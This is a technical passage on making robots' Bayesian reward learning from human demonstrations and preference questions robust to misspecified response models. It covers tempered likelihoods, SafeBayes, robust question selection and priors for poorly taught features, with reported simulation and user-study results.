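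These experiments used demonstrations and corrections, but the idea also works for comparisons. Suppose a person cares only about the motor's whine. If noise is unrelated to speed and clearance, their answers will look random and β will be low. If faster trips are louder, the robot will instead become confident that they dislike speed. Repeating a question can help separate carelessness from a missing feature. A distracted person who is right 60% of the time gives the same answer twice only 52% of the time, while someone who listens to the motor nearly always gives the same answer. However, people may also repeat an answer because they remember it.

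When the reward model appears to be missing a feature, a more flexible model may help. In simulations from *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear reward model stopped improving while it still mispredicted more than 10% of preferences, but a Gaussian process kept improving. However, a more flexible model can also more easily fit a careless answer as if it were a real preference.

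### Giving every answer less weight

A designer who doesn't know what is wrong with the response model can make the robot learn more slowly from every answer. The generalised Bayesian update raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × P(answers | w)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the belief never changes. Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies the evidence in the log odds by η. In the 90%-against-60% case, setting η to ln(1.5)/ln(9), or about 0.18, changes odds of 81 to 1 into the correct 2.25 to 1. The same η corrects the odds for every other split as well.

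When the same error can affect all of a person's answers, the right η is different for every number of answers. For example, if the person may have misread the buttons, η = 1/4 gives the right odds after four answers, but η has to be 1/14 after fourteen.

For the person who guesses on 10% of questions, η widens the belief but doesn't move its centre. After 100 clearance questions, the true weight was 3.4 spreads from the centre. Bringing it within two spreads requires an η of about 0.35 after 100 questions and 0.022 after 1,600. In both cases, the robot has to treat the answers as if there were only about 35. This makes it suitably unsure, but a robot that follows the mean will still act on a weight of about 0.66.

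In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) propose SafeBayes, an algorithm that chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it goes through the observations in order and predicts each one from those before it. The loss for each prediction is the average loss of the individual parameter values in the belief. SafeBayes picks the η with the smallest total loss.

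One test of SafeBayes used curve fitting. The model assumed equal noise everywhere, but about half of the data points lay exactly on the true line. These noise-free points led ordinary Bayes to overly complicated curves. With 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Learning η as one more unknown by ordinary Bayesian methods didn't lower η nearly enough.

The evidence comes from regression on simulated data, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to see whether the same problem occurs in real data. Choosing η this way would also be hard with only a few dozen answers. SafeBayes picks a very low η only when the ordinary belief fails to concentrate. In the guessing example, the belief concentrates steadily on the wrong weight, so the algorithm would probably leave η close to 1.

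### Choosing questions when the model may be wrong

In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) apply the same power when the robot chooses its questions, and derive it from a game. The experimenter chooses questions, and an opponent chooses how the world really produces weights and answers, within a fixed Kullback-Leibler distance of the experimenter's model. The experimenter's best response to the worst case is to update with the likelihood raised to a power α below 1 and to replace ordinary information gain with a more cautious measure.

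In the 90%-against-60% case, the robot valued its first question at 0.53 bits, when the correct value was 0.03. With α = 0.18, the cautious measure gives 0.13 bits. That is still too high, but a robot that subtracted 0.2 bits for the person's time would now correctly decide not to ask. As α approaches 0, the measured value of every question also approaches 0. Abdulsamad and colleagues leave the designer to choose α according to how much the designer trusts the model.

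*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) also uses one generalised update both to choose questions and to learn from the answers. In one test, a simulated agent answered ten questions, each comparing two baskets of goods. With a power of 0.6, the error in the learned preferences was low when the model was right, when some of the data were outliers, and when the assumed noise was wrong.

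The same approach, with a power of 0.2, did worse in a drug-dosing task. It learned too slowly when the model was right, and its predictions got worse with more data when the model was wrong. Other versions of the update, which give less weight to outliers, worked better in this task but need a smooth likelihood, so they couldn't handle the basket choices. Barlas and colleagues note that few methods exist for choosing the power before there are any data.

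Robustness doesn't always require a new measure for choosing questions. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses ordinary information gain to choose questions for experts about which variables cause which others. Its questions still worked when simulated experts departed from the assumed response model in several ways. In simulations for *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), a hybrid of two ways of choosing questions had 30% less error than a rival method when the answers were noisy. In both cases the researchers chose which errors to simulate, so the results may not apply to the errors real people make.

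### Asking about what the person taught poorly

Sometimes the robot can identify which part of its belief is unreliable. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu consider a robot that first learns from demonstrations and then asks preference questions. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may focus on the laptop and pay little attention to how close the arm comes to people. A robot that assumes the person attended to everything may become confident that distance from people doesn't matter.

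One method starts from an earlier technique that sorts features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The first two groups come from patterns of variation in the demonstrations, and a language model picks out the irrelevant features from a description of the task. The robot draws samples from its belief after the demonstrations, fits a Gaussian prior to them, and adjusts that prior for each group. It keeps the mean and spread for well-taught features, makes the prior flat for poorly taught ones, and concentrates the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. Ordinary information gain then favours questions about the poorly taught features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there.

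The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. The response model then uses its separate β for each feature:

P(A | Q, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁w₁ΔΦ₁ + … + β_d w_d ΔΦ_d)))

Features the robot asks about get a positive coefficient and the rest get 0, so an answer changes only the likelihood of the weights for the features in the question.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distracting objects. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories that its mean weights ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3%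 after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the person had neglected both their distance from the arm and the direction the utensil pointed.

Changing only the prior for irrelevant features helped less, and fitting a Gaussian without changing the prior did worse than the standard method. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from discarding false confidence about the neglected features. The sorting step can also mislabel a well-taught feature as poorly taught, which makes the robot discard good information and start out worse.

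Telling the person where to focus had a drawback. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then fell. When the researchers added explanations to the standard method, its performance levelled off below what it reached without them. The cause is the limit on the length of w. Suppose the robot has learned a weight of 0.8 on speed, and answers about clearance alone then raise the weight on clearance to 0.9. With a maximum length of 1, the weight on speed can now be at most 0.44. Clearance then has at least twice the weight of speed, although no answer compared the two. The paper suggests widening the person's focus as the robot learns more, but leaves this to future work.

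In the user study, 12 people answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks under four conditions, with or without the new prior and with or without explanations. The prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations, and one wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

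The researchers gave the participants their objectives, simulated the initial demonstrations, and supplied the correct sorting of the features, so the study doesn't test the whole process. They also measured the quality of the learned reward, but not whether the belief was calibrated.

The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, using simulated demonstrations and answers. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat on the counter, the knife still passed much closer to the cat after ten questions with the standard method than with the new prior. When the demonstrations had neglected where the knife pointed, the two methods behaved similarly, because the knife's direction already varied so much across the available trajectories that useful comparisons were easy to find.
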